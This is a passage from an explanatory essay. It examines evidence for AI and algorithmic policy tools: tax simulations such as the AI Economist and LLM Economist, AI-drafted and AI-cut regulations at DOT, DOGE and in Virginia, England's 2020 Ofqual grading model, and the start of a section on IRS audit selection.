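That is a respectable result for rates nobody had tuned on people, but it's weaker than the simulation suggested, and the clear win came on a measure the planner had not trained on. The researchers also discarded 14 of the 125 rounds because the players had together produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They had evidence of dropped connections and idle players, but productivity is half of the equality-productivity score, so the rule would also have removed any round in which a tax system had made people give up.

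Even in a simple game with a few dozen players, people also differed from the simulated workers by blocking each other's way to the wood and stone, and sometimes trapping a rival in a corner. The simulated workers may not have learned to do this because they could profit from trading with each other.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to how governments used statistics to predict the effects of policy. Past data show how people behaved while they expected the old policy to continue. When the policy changes, people change their expectations and then their behaviour, so the old pattern doesn't reliably predict the effects of the new policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies this objection to interest rates. If a central bank repeatedly departs from its usual conduct, the public will notice and adjust, and estimates from the earlier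 period will no longer describe how the economy responds.

Zheng and colleagues state that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt along with the policy. This is fair within the simulation, because workers relearn what suits them under a new tax schedule, and the planner doesn't treat their hours as fixed. Economists usually answer Lucas in a similar way, by modelling what people want and can do, in the hope that these stay the same when policy changes.

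Some things in the simulation do stay the same, however, including the workers' skills, how much each kind of effort lowers their utility, and the value of η. The researchers tuned these so that incomes under the US federal schedule roughly matched those Americans reported in 2018. The simulation therefore does use past data, which came from a single tax regime.

A model's success in matching incomes under one tax schedule is little evidence that it will predict incomes under another. For example, two models of a worker who earns 100 coins at a 20% tax rate might assume constant elasticities of 0.87 and 3. Both fit the data from the 20% years equally well, so a government cannot use those data to choose between them. If the rate rises to 50%, the first model predicts that the worker will earn 66 coins and the second predicts 24. Tax revenue would rise from 20 coins to 33 under the first model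 and fall to 12 under the second.

Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world", because the simulation isn't grounded in real data and doesn't represent the full range of choices people face. The AI Economist therefore avoids the Lucas critique only for its simulated workers, whose preferences the researchers defined. Applying it to real taxpayers would replace the problem of estimating how people respond to taxes with that of choosing a utility formula that makes simulated workers respond as real people would.

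### Language models as taxpayers

Having language models play the workers might make them more lifelike. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers with a small version of Meta's Llama model. They drew the workers' skills from US census data and gave each a written persona, such as a teacher who values public services or an entrepreneur who resents tax. Another copy of the model acted as planner, proposing changes to the seven federal tax brackets based on the results of earlier schedules.

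In the main experiment, a worker's utility depended partly on whether the language model judged the worker's persona to be satisfied with its taxes. Dissatisfaction could halve the worker's utility. In one example, the model played an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 and accepted a 32% rate because it left 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65. The planner could therefore raise welfare by keeping tax rates just within thresholds like this one, and nothing suggests that real entrepreneurs share them.

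The planner's final schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal schedule. Karten and colleagues also tried variations on the schedule along a grid, and the best of these scored 114% higher than the US schedule, or about 11% higher than the planner's.

The researchers label the grid-search result "Saez", which is misleading. They could not estimate a single elasticity for these workers, so they did not use the Saez formula. The search started from the language-model planner's own schedule and kept the best one it found, so it could hardly do worse. The result therefore shows that there were better schedules close to the planner's, not that economic theory beat the language model. In a simpler version with three brackets and no personas, the researchers did use the Saez formula, again starting from the planner's solution, and the result again beat the planner's. Yet the paper's abstract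 claims an improvement on Saez solutions.

The US schedule was a weak baseline because Congress didn't design it to maximise this scoring formula or to satisfy these personas. A large gain over it mostly shows that optimising a score raises the score. It is a better test to compare the planner with a tax formula that has been tuned as carefully, as Zheng and colleagues did with the elasticity of 3. Anyone could also search near the winning schedule with little effort, and here that search found a sizeable shortfall. The best point on a grid needs to be scored again in fresh runs, as does the best of 1,000 rules. But all these comparisons use the same simulated workers and scoring formula, so none would reveal that the workers were unrealistic.

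In some runs, Karten and colleagues have the workers vote for a new planner each year. They say this mitigates the Lucas critique by letting institutions change along with the economy. It is hard to see why, because the critique concerns whether the model predicts people's responses correctly, and elections among simulated workers don't make those predictions more accurate.

Another simulation from the same year gives a reason to worry about the predictions. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, had language models play 50 households over 120 months. They scored the economy on equality times productivity, but instead of giving the planner that formula as its objective, they showed it both figures and asked it to choose the best rates for society. Over the long run, the planner outperformed the Saez formula, the US schedule and an economy without taxes.

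The economy without taxes was the least productive in TaxAgent, with unemployment above 10%, but always the most productive in the AI Economist. Both teams measured productivity by the workers' wealth, and both said their result fitted what economists already know. A government that used the two simulations to find out whether cutting taxes would raise output would get opposite answers.

### Checking the simulated people

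Simulations of societies are often tested only for plausibility. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg, who found that 15 of 35 studies of societies simulated with language models relied on this test alone. Some of the evidence for the AI Economist is also only that its results look plausible. Its low-skilled workers learned to gather and its high-skilled workers learned to build, which resembles real specialisation but would happen under a wide range of assumptions about tax.

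Internal consistency is a stricter test, though it has a similar limit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports that the accounts in its model of tax policy balance to machine precision, but acknowledges that nobody has yet matched the model to observed data. *AgentEconomist* (2026) instead gives its simulated households the profiles of real families from a long-running American survey. This makes the starting point realistic but, as with the two models of the worker earning 100 coins, does not establish how the households will react when something changes.

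Some work does test reactions. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) examines whether prices, wages and wealth in a simulated town respond to shocks as they would in a real economy. The simulation's ledger accounts for every payment, so money can't appear from nowhere, and the paper traces the mechanism behind a failure. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) covers 4,500 runs in which five language models chose working hours under three tax schedules. All five picked the highest-scoring option when clearly instructed to. When their instructions conflicted, Claude mostly stayed with that option, GLM tended to choose fewer hours, a small GPT model tended to choose more, and Qwen went both ways. Anyone who simulated taxpayers with one of these models would therefore get results that depended partly on which company's model they used.

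The most promising design is a backtest, in which researchers fit a model to data from before a policy and then compare its predictions with what people did afterwards. *S²-MAS* (2026) partly does this for household spending. It fits one benchmark model of a rational household only to spending from before the policy, and fixes the settings of another before scoring any outcomes, so that nobody can adjust them to make the result look better. In the fitted model, the best value for how patient households are was at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, which may mean that the model was wrong.

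A successful backtest would be evidence, but only about a policy that a government has tried. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that accurate prediction can't validate a simulation in the usual way, because nobody observes what would have happened under policies that governments didn't choose. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) recommends testing simulations on later data and comparing the results with simple statistical forecasts. It accepts that observational data alone can't establish the effects of alternative policies, and suggests checking that the simulated effects at least go in a sensible direction, such as stricter rules producing more compliance. That check would not have settled the disagreement over taxes and output, because the teams disagreed about which direction was sensible.

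Officials may not keep this distinction in mind. In a study of emergency planning at one institution, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports that policymakers found simulations most useful where they could validate the behaviour, and that trust gained in mundane scenarios then extended to novel ones. Lucas warned about extending trust in this way, since success under familiar conditions is weak evidence about how people will behave under a policy they have never experienced.

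Governments could reduce the risk by changing tax rates gradually. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* describes an exception to the Lucas critique for changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. A tax authority could move one rate by a point or two towards the simulated schedule, compare what people earn with the simulation's forecast, and stop if the two diverge. But the effect of such a small change might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in incomes. And after several steps in the same direction, taxpayers would work out where the rates were heading and plan for it.

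## Regulations drafted and cut with language models in 2025 and 2026

The AI Economist scored every tax schedule with a formula for welfare. Governments that began applying language models to real regulations in 2025 mostly reported simpler figures, such as how long a draft took or how many rules they had removed. These figures are easy to collect, but they provide very little evidence of how the rules affect people.

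### Twenty minutes per draft

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation, whose regulations cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90% of the work, according to staff who spoke to ProPublica. At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he said the rules only had to be "good enough" and added, "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

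At the demonstration, the presenter typed in some keywords and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a change it wants to make. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. Minutes per draft measures only speed, so by that measure the draft was a success even if the legal text was missing.

The Department of Transportation's known use of AI is more modest. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used it to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished in January 2026. By August, agencies were mainly using or testing AI to handle public comments on proposed rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The Department of Transportation was sorting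 comments by subject and sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a tool to judge whether each commenter supported a proposal, opposed it or was neutral.

### Half of all federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending, built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that federal law no longer required. About 100,000 could be repealed, according to a presentation dated 1 July 2025 and reported in Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The deadline was January 2026, which would have meant repealing nearly 500 rules a day.

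DOGE also promised to save $1.5 trillion in costs and, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, "93% of Man Hours". None of these numbers measures whether a rule works. Neither does the tool's criterion, which is whether the law requires the rule, because Congress often allows an agency to regulate without requiring it to. A pipeline inspection rule could be legally optional and still prevent explosions, and even a perfect classifier would list it for repeal. Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, relays a report that the tool also misread the law.

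In the presentation, DOGE claimed that staff had already used its own tool in more than 1,000 regulatory assessments at the housing department and to write "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. DOGE has since disbanded, and Aida concedes in *Ticking the Boxes* that it is tempting to dismiss the whole proposal as marketing, but the idea has outlasted DOGE. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

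### Virginia counts requirements

In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin told Virginia's state agencies to remove 25% of their regulatory requirements, and they had already streamlined 26.8% by the time he announced an AI project in July 2025. Youngkin ordered the use of software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, across all state agencies to try to reduce regulation by one-third, according to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* WHRO (2025) reported that Vulcan's contract was for three months and $150,000.

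Virginia eventually reduced or streamlined over 119,000 requirements, or 35.7%, according to the Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Achievements*. The increase from 26.8% doesn't show how much the software contributed, since agencies were already cutting requirements without it.

Suppose a care home has to test its fire alarm every month, and two chapters of the code require it to file the same form. Deleting the duplicate form and deleting the alarm test would each count as removing one requirement. According to Broughel (2025), in *The Virginia Model of Regulatory Reform*, the state transport department eliminated 9,000 requirements in a single action, 2.8% of the code. That counted as more than a tenth of the progress needed to reach the 25% goal, regardless of whether the requirements were obsolete paperwork or useful safeguards.

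These figures would look the same whether or not Virginia had cut the wrong things. The office also claims savings of $1.4 billion a year, which is closer to what the public cares about. Its summary gives no matching figure for any benefits lost, so a reader can't tell whether the savings were worth it.

The AI project did some checking that the count leaves out. Reeve Bull, who ran the office, describes in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* how the software compared each regulation with the statute it cited and separated the requirements the statute demanded from those it left to the agency. Software can also flag a requirement that contradicts its statute, such as a $200 fee where the law allows $100. This is like testing a program against its specification, and a lawyer can confirm each finding by reading the two passages.

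The software also estimated the costs and benefits of existing rules. A preliminary estimate took about 20 seconds, and one that searched the web for studies took 15 to 20 minutes. Where the software found no source, it supplied a guess and labelled it as one. Bull says officials should use the results only to decide which rules deserve a closer look. That seems sensible, because an estimate assembled from published studies is a forecast and includes no observation of what the rule has done in Virginia.

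Comparisons with other states are closer to evidence about effects. Bull cites a profession for which Wyoming requires half as many hours of training, "without any evidence of poor results". This is a good reason to investigate, but the argument holds only if somebody in Wyoming has been recording the results.

Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, ended the programme. The Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), an executive order in force since 1 July, rescinds the AI order, both 2022 orders behind the reduction target, and all guidance on the AI pilot. It does not forbid agencies to use AI, but they no longer have a percentage target to meet.

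### What American law already checks

Repealing a federal regulation usually takes the same procedure as making one, so a list of 100,000 candidates for repeal is only a first step. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Ascher (2026) summarises it in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with a detailed legal and factual justification. Anyone with standing can then challenge the rule in court.

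Judges ask whether the rule is within the agency's powers, and whether it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule fails this second test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
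|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Wrong facts, forgotten costs, practical problems that people in the trade recognise | Harm to people who never comment, effects nobody foresees |
| Reasoned explanation | Gaps that become obvious when somebody has to write out the argument | A poor rule with a fluent justification |
| Court review | Missing or contradicted evidence, neglected problems, rules without legal authority | A well-argued rule that fails in practice, a bad rule that nobody challenges |
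| Later review of effects | A rule that has not worked | Effects that nobody recorded |

The first three checks either happen before a rule has had much effect or concern the record the agency compiled beforehand. Pipeline leaks can continue even after a judge finds that an agency had good reason to expect fewer of them.

Later review is the only one of the four that examines results directly, and it is the weakest. Bull says that fewer than 2% of federal regulations are classed as economically significant, the category that requires a detailed cost-benefit analysis. He adds that agencies have no duty to repeat the analysis once a rule is in force. Past presidents have asked agencies to review old rules, with what he calls "paltry results". Bull has an interest in the argument because he is recommending software for the job, but the gap he describes is real.

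Virginia's new order requires agencies to review each regulation every four years. They must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has attracted, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other law, and how much has changed since the last evaluation. The public gets at least 21 days to comment. These questions are better than a count, but an agency could answer all of them without measuring what the rule has achieved.

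The United Arab Emirates plans to address this gap more directly by linking laws to data on their effects. The plan's value would depend on which effects the government records and how it separates them from the effects of other changes. If road deaths fall after a new speed limit, for example, safer cars may be the reason. A language model connected to the database would have as much difficulty as a human analyst in identifying the cause, and might give a confident explanation whether or not it was correct.

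### What happens when drafts multiply

Agencies used to spend months writing the justification for a regulation, and that work was part of the check on the regulation. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The presenter at the Department of Transportation reportedly described most of the explanatory text in its regulatory documents as "word salad" that Gemini could supply. But courts use that text as a proxy to judge whether an agency reasoned properly, and a language model can produce it with much less work than the reasoning itself takes.

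Someone still has to check the text that a model drafts. Suppose an agency has ten lawyers who each have 160 hours a month for this, and a proper check takes 40 hours. Together they can check 40 drafts a month. If the agency starts producing 200 a month, they can either spend eight hours on each or check 40 properly and leave 160 waiting. The number of lawyers at the Department of Transportation was also falling. ProPublica found that more than 100 had left since Trump returned to office, amid a net loss of nearly 4,000 of the department's 57,000 employees.

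Ascher therefore argues that agencies should use language models only as fast as their staff can review the output. He also thinks agencies should avoid using the models for tasks where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can verify a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading the decision. A claim that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent is much harder to verify, because the lawyer has to search for cases the model left out.

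Public comments raise the same problem. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) counts accuracy among the purposes of the procedure and notes that mass campaigns can send an agency thousands or even millions of comments. Language models make such campaigns easier, and agencies respond by using models to sort the comments. According to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the British government said that its tool, Consult, sorted over 50,000 responses about water reform in around two hours for £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read every response. They may have checked a sample properly, which could be enough to estimate how often the tool puts a response under the wrong theme.

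A sample is less useful for finding a rare but important comment. An American agency has to answer every significant objection, and one engineer may have spotted a flaw that 50,000 other people missed. A tool could correctly label her comment "opposed" without recording the flaw.

Ascher suggests backtesting the model by having it summarise the comments on an old rule and comparing its summary with the agency's own analysis from the time. This test treats the agency's analysis as correct, so if the staff had overlooked the engineer's comment, a model that noticed it would appear wrong. A person would need to read the comments behind each disagreement before deciding whether the model or the agency was wrong.

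More drafts also mean more work for outsiders. A trade association or safety charity can study only a limited number of proposals during their comment periods, and a court reviews a rule only if somebody sues. Challengers may not know that a model wrote the rule. Agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, but whether they must disclose its use in a particular rulemaking is arguable, according to Notice & Comment. Even a successful challenge might protect only the people who brought it if judges may not strike down a rule for everyone. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide that question, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

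### Two rulings about grants

The two rulings closest to a decision on an AI-written regulation concern government grants. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that DOGE had acted unconstitutionally in cancelling more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants. Two staff members had fed grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, one of them testified that he had not defined DEI for the model and didn't know how it interpreted the term.

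The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had not tainted the final decisions. McMahon held that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually plain evidence of discrimination. For example, ChatGPT flagged a grant to a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. A human reviewer applying the same criterion might have left no written reason.

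IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Backed DOGE 'Blatantly Used' ChatGPT and DEI, LGBTQ Keywords* reports that Nathan Cavanaugh, one of the two staff members, defended the cuts as part of an effort to reduce the federal deficit from $2 trillion to nearly zero. He admitted that DOGE had not done so. The cancelled grants were worth a little over $100 million, or about 0.005% of that deficit.

The other ruling applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The Department of Health and Human Services had restricted grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to programmes that teach only abstinence. Judge Christopher Cooper issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the challengers were likely to succeed. The department had given no explanation or evidence for applying the restriction to every age group, and its notices cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims. He called this "a hallmark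 of AI-generated citations", according to The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies on Teen Pregnancy*.

Cooper did not need to establish whether a model had written the notices. Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* predicts that courts will treat regulations the same way and strike down any that ignore key evidence, whether or not the agency used AI. It is harder to say whether an agency breaks the law by approving a model's draft without thinking about it, even if the draft contains no obvious mistake. Ascher considers the argument that it does reasonable but untested.

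### Does AI make drafting better or worse?

In Congress, the House Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into bills. Staff and outside groups now send it drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. The office spends more time fixing these drafts than it would spend writing the bills from scratch, according to an August Politico report relayed in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026).

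That comparison comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office, and nobody appears to have timed the two methods on the same bill. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials about the strain on the office, which prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced. The office has been hiring, but the average experience of its lawyers has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019 and 2020, and 58% of them have served for less than ten years.

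In Virginia, by contrast, Bull says reviewing AI-generated material was far faster than producing it. Both accounts could be right. Virginia's staff were mostly reviewing suggestions about existing rules, which they could consider one at a time and ignore if wrong. The House lawyers have to make an entire new bill fit with existing law, and if the draft rests on a misunderstanding, fixing its sentences won't help.

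In Estonia, a member of the public built an error-finding tool by describing it to an AI, and the tool flagged a mistake in gambling-tax legislation. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month, Stokel-Walker reports. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, responded by encouraging parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

One success does not show how reliable the tool is. If it raised 49 false alarms for every real mistake it found, parliament's lawyers would have to spend time dismissing them. It could also miss most mistakes and still have found this one. But a missed mistake leaves parliament no worse off than before, provided the lawyers still read the bills as carefully as they did without the tool.

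The Estonian mistake was also easy to recognise once somebody had pointed it out, because a gambling tax that online casinos can avoid clearly fails its purpose. The treasury would probably have noticed the missing money eventually. A drafting error that weakened a safety inspection would not have shown up in monthly revenue figures.

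## England's 2020 exam grades and success measured in the aggregate

Estonia's gambling-tax mistake cost the treasury money every month, so a national total could have exposed it. When an algorithm graded pupils in England in 2020, the national totals were close to what the government had asked for, and the mistakes were in individual pupils' grades.

Most English pupils bound for university take A-level exams at 18. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities make offers that depend on them. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that the coronavirus pandemic had forced him to cancel that summer's exams. Two weeks later, in *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, Williamson (2020) told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to have grades calculated from teachers' judgements. Ofqual was to standardise the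 method across schools and, as far as possible, keep the national distribution of grades similar to earlier years. In its reply, Ofqual (2020) promised to have due regard to this.

In a second direction, dated 13 August, Williamson recalled that his over-riding priority had been for pupils to get grades that reflected their work. Before publishing anything, Ofqual could check the national distribution of grades but not whether a grade reflected a pupil's work, because nobody had sat the exam.

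The March direction also limited appeals to whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly. A pupil could object to a typing error in her school's past results, but not to the rule that her grade should depend on them. If she still disagreed, she could sit an exam once schools reopened.

### Why Ofqual did not rely on teachers' grades

Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils at each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report on the model, calculates that the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or better from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day, although they knew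 that some pupils have a bad day.

Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their pupils more than the grades they estimated. In earlier research, teachers' estimates had correlated with actual grades at between 0.76 and 0.85, and a teacher who overestimates every pupil by one grade can still rank them correctly.

### How the model graded a class

The model started from the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in the same subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16:

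predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of past pupils who got a given grade or better, p is the share expected to do so based on their GCSE results and the national pattern, and q is the same expected share for this year's pupils. Some pupils have no GCSE record, so r shrinks the adjustment. It is the lower of the proportion of this year's pupils with a record and the proportion of past pupils with one.

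Suppose 60 pupils took biology at one school in those three years. None got an A*, three got an A, 12 a B, 21 a C, 15 a D, eight an E and one a U. This year's class has 20 pupils, all with GCSE records, so r is 1. The class has the same mix of GCSE results as the past pupils, except that Amina, who is in the top tenth nationally, replaces a pupil in the fifth tenth. In Ofqual's worked example, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. Amina therefore adds (36.1 − 0.5)/20, or about 1.8 percentage points, to the class's predicted share of A*s.

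| | A* | A or better | B or better | C or better | D or better | E or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pupils | 0% | 5% | 25% | 60% | 85% | 98.3% |
| Adjustment, in points | +1.8 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.0 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Prediction | 1.8% | 8.6% | 28.4% | 62.0% | 85.7% | 98.4% |
| Pupils out of 20 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| Rounded | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 20 |

The class gets no A*s, two As, four Bs, six Cs, five Ds and three Es, and the teacher's ranking decides who gets which. Amina is ranked first, so she gets an A, even if her teacher gave her an A* and she would have earned one in the exam. Her GCSE results do raise two classmates' grades. Without those results, the class would have had one A and four Bs, so the second pupil would have got a B instead of an A, and the sixth a C instead of a B.

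Finally, the exam boards spaced the pupils out within each grade and moved the grade boundaries to fit a national prediction for the subject. Amina is about nine-tenths of the way up the A band. She would get an A* only if the national boundary fell by about a tenth of a grade, a change unrelated to her ability in biology.

Small classes were an exception, because a few past results are a poor guide to how a few new pupils will do. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils that year and the number in past years, an average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model did not use those grades, and in between it blended them with its statistical grades. Amina's class, with 20 pupils and 60 past pupils, has a harmonic mean of 30. She would have kept her teacher's A* in a class of three with nine past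 pupils, which has a harmonic mean of 4.5. A pupil at a school with no past results in the subject would also have kept the teacher's grade, however large the class.

### The backtest

Ofqual tested 11 candidate models by using each to predict 2019's grades from earlier years' data and measuring how often the predicted grade matched the one the pupil got. Keeping 2019's results out of the historical data mattered because a model can fit the results it was built from and still predict badly.

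The comparison covered biology, French, drama and religious studies at A level, and four GCSE subjects. The three models that started directly from a school's past grades did well throughout, although one regression model was about as accurate. Ofqual also needed a model that four exam boards could run identically for up to 157 qualifications, and some of the regression models did not converge on a solution.

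For a wider range of subjects, Ofqual reported that the chosen model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A levels, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. It exceeded 90% in only 12 of 22 GCSE subjects, partly because GCSEs have more grades, but reached 99% in English language, English literature and maths.

The real exercise used teachers' rankings of their pupils, but for the backtest Ofqual ranked pupils by their marks in the 2019 exams. The backtest therefore shows how accurate the model would have been if every teacher had ranked every pupil perfectly. When a teacher swaps two pupils across a grade boundary, both get the wrong grade, and the backtest could not count such errors. Ofqual states that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings, but it describes tied marks as the only limitation of using exam marks this way.

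Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is uncertain too. The model matched pupils' 2019 grades about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking produces the grade a senior examiner would have given. The comparison is fair up to a point, and since those grades contained marking errors, even an excellent model could not have matched them all. But marking errors are partly random, while the model would err in the same direction for pupils like Amina at every school like hers.

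### An equality analysis of schools

To see whether the model would disadvantage particular groups, Ofqual tested whether the difference between each school's predicted and actual 2019 results varied with its proportions of girls, pupils with special educational needs, pupils eligible for free school meals, and other groups. The effects were small. The strongest was in GCSE history, where a ten-point rise in the share of white pupils on free school meals was associated with an overestimate of 1.6 points in the share getting grade 4 or above. Ofqual, which had not set out to narrow existing gaps between groups, concluded that the model would not widen them.

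Average error by group is only one statistical definition of fairness, and the analysis treated each school as a unit. If the model grades one pupil too low and her classmate too high, the school's average can still be right. For A levels, Ofqual looked only at the shares of pupils getting A or better and C or better, so lowering an A* to an A would not have changed either share.

The backtest did contain a warning about schools like Amina's. In A-level biology, predictions were less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual said this did not indicate a disadvantage, because the estimates were unbiased, meaning they were not too high or too low on average. But estimates can be unbiased across a group of schools even if pupils there are more likely than others to get the wrong grade.

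Ofqual could have run a more searching test on the same data by picking out the pupils who in 2019 got a better grade than anyone at their school had in the previous three years, and checking what grades the model gave them. Instead, it broke down the backtest results by type of school, such as by size or past results.

### Correct totals and wrong grades

If Ofqual had assigned 2019's A-level grades at random to the pupils of 2020, the national distribution would have matched 2019's exactly. If the grades that pupils deserved had the same distribution, about 19% of entries would have received the right grade and about 53% would have been within one grade of it. The model did much better in the backtest, with 90% within one grade, but that result is less impressive when compared with 53% rather than zero.

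Correcting a total can make individual grades less accurate. Suppose each of 20 pupils has a three-in-four chance of getting her good-day grade in the exam and a one-in-four chance of getting the grade below. A teacher who predicts a good day for everyone will get 15 grades right on average, but the total will be five grades too high. To correct the total, someone has to lower five pupils' grades without knowing who would have had a bad day. If those pupils are chosen at random, the average number of correct grades falls from 15 to 12.5 (15 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25).

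A good ranking reduces this loss because it helps identify which pupils were closest to dropping a grade. But a teacher can make the best guess for every pupil and still produce a total that is too high. A regulator that insists on the right total may then have to accept more wrong grades.

### Results day and the reversal

Before the results came out, Ofqual assured schools that its model gave the fairest and most accurate results possible, and that it expected national results to be broadly in line with earlier years. The A-level grades that pupils received on 13 August roughly met that expectation, with the share of grades at A or above 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

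Exam boards lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. Ofqual's summary instead emphasised that 96.4% of final grades matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. By that measure, a drop from A to B was a success. Teachers had put 37.7% of entries at A or above, but only about 27.6% received those grades. At least one entry in ten, or more than 70,000, therefore fell from an A or A* to a B or lower.

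Pupils in small classes mostly escaped this. The subjects in which many schools had few pupils finished furthest above the national prediction.

| A-level subject | Schools where teachers' grades stood | A or above, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | +19.7 points |
| German | 69.7% | +15.8 points |
| French | 51.2% | +10.1 points |
| History | 11.3% | +1.3 points |
| Biology | 8.1% | +0.6 points |

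Ofqual had foreseen the problem. It could have kept the national totals level by marking larger classes down to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them. That was probably the better choice, though it meant two equally good pupils could get different grades because one had more classmates. Private schools, where A-level classes tend to be smaller, stood to gain more than large state colleges.

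Pupils protested, and the model's grades lasted four days. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), which updated the technical report that December, reports that pupils kept their calculated grade if it was higher.

### Ofqual's defence

Ofqual argued that standardisation was mainly meant to make grades fair between pupils at different schools. Some teachers had been generous and others strict, and there had been no time to train them to a common standard. With unadjusted grades, a pupil with a strict teacher would lose a university place to an equally good pupil whose teacher was generous. Pupils from 2019 and 2021 would also compete against inflated grades.

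Grades rose as expected. In December, Ofqual's new head, Glenys Stacey (2020), reported in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that A and A* grades had risen by 13 percentage points, and GCSE grades of 4 or above by nine. Ofqual (2020) expected the 2021 results to look very similar, and accepted that pupils would not need to show as much knowledge as in 2019 to get the same grade.

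A rise of 13 points in one year is strong evidence that the teachers' grades were too high overall, but neither the rise nor the model showed which pupils' grades were too high. The technical report concedes that "we will never know" whether disappointed pupils would have done better in an exam.

Ofqual also defended its choice by arguing that nobody could have tested a method that gave more weight to teachers' grades on earlier years' data, because no comparable grades existed. This is a good reason to be wary of such a method. But Ofqual had no comparable rankings from earlier years either, and its own model used teachers' rankings to decide every pupil's grade except in small classes.

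## How the US tax authority chooses whom to audit

Ofqual could not compare its model's grades with exam results in 2020, because there were none. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, can compare its programs' choices with a small random sample of tax returns that it also examines. It aims most audits at returns that look wrong. Economists have used the random sample to work out what the IRS would have found if it had chosen other returns.

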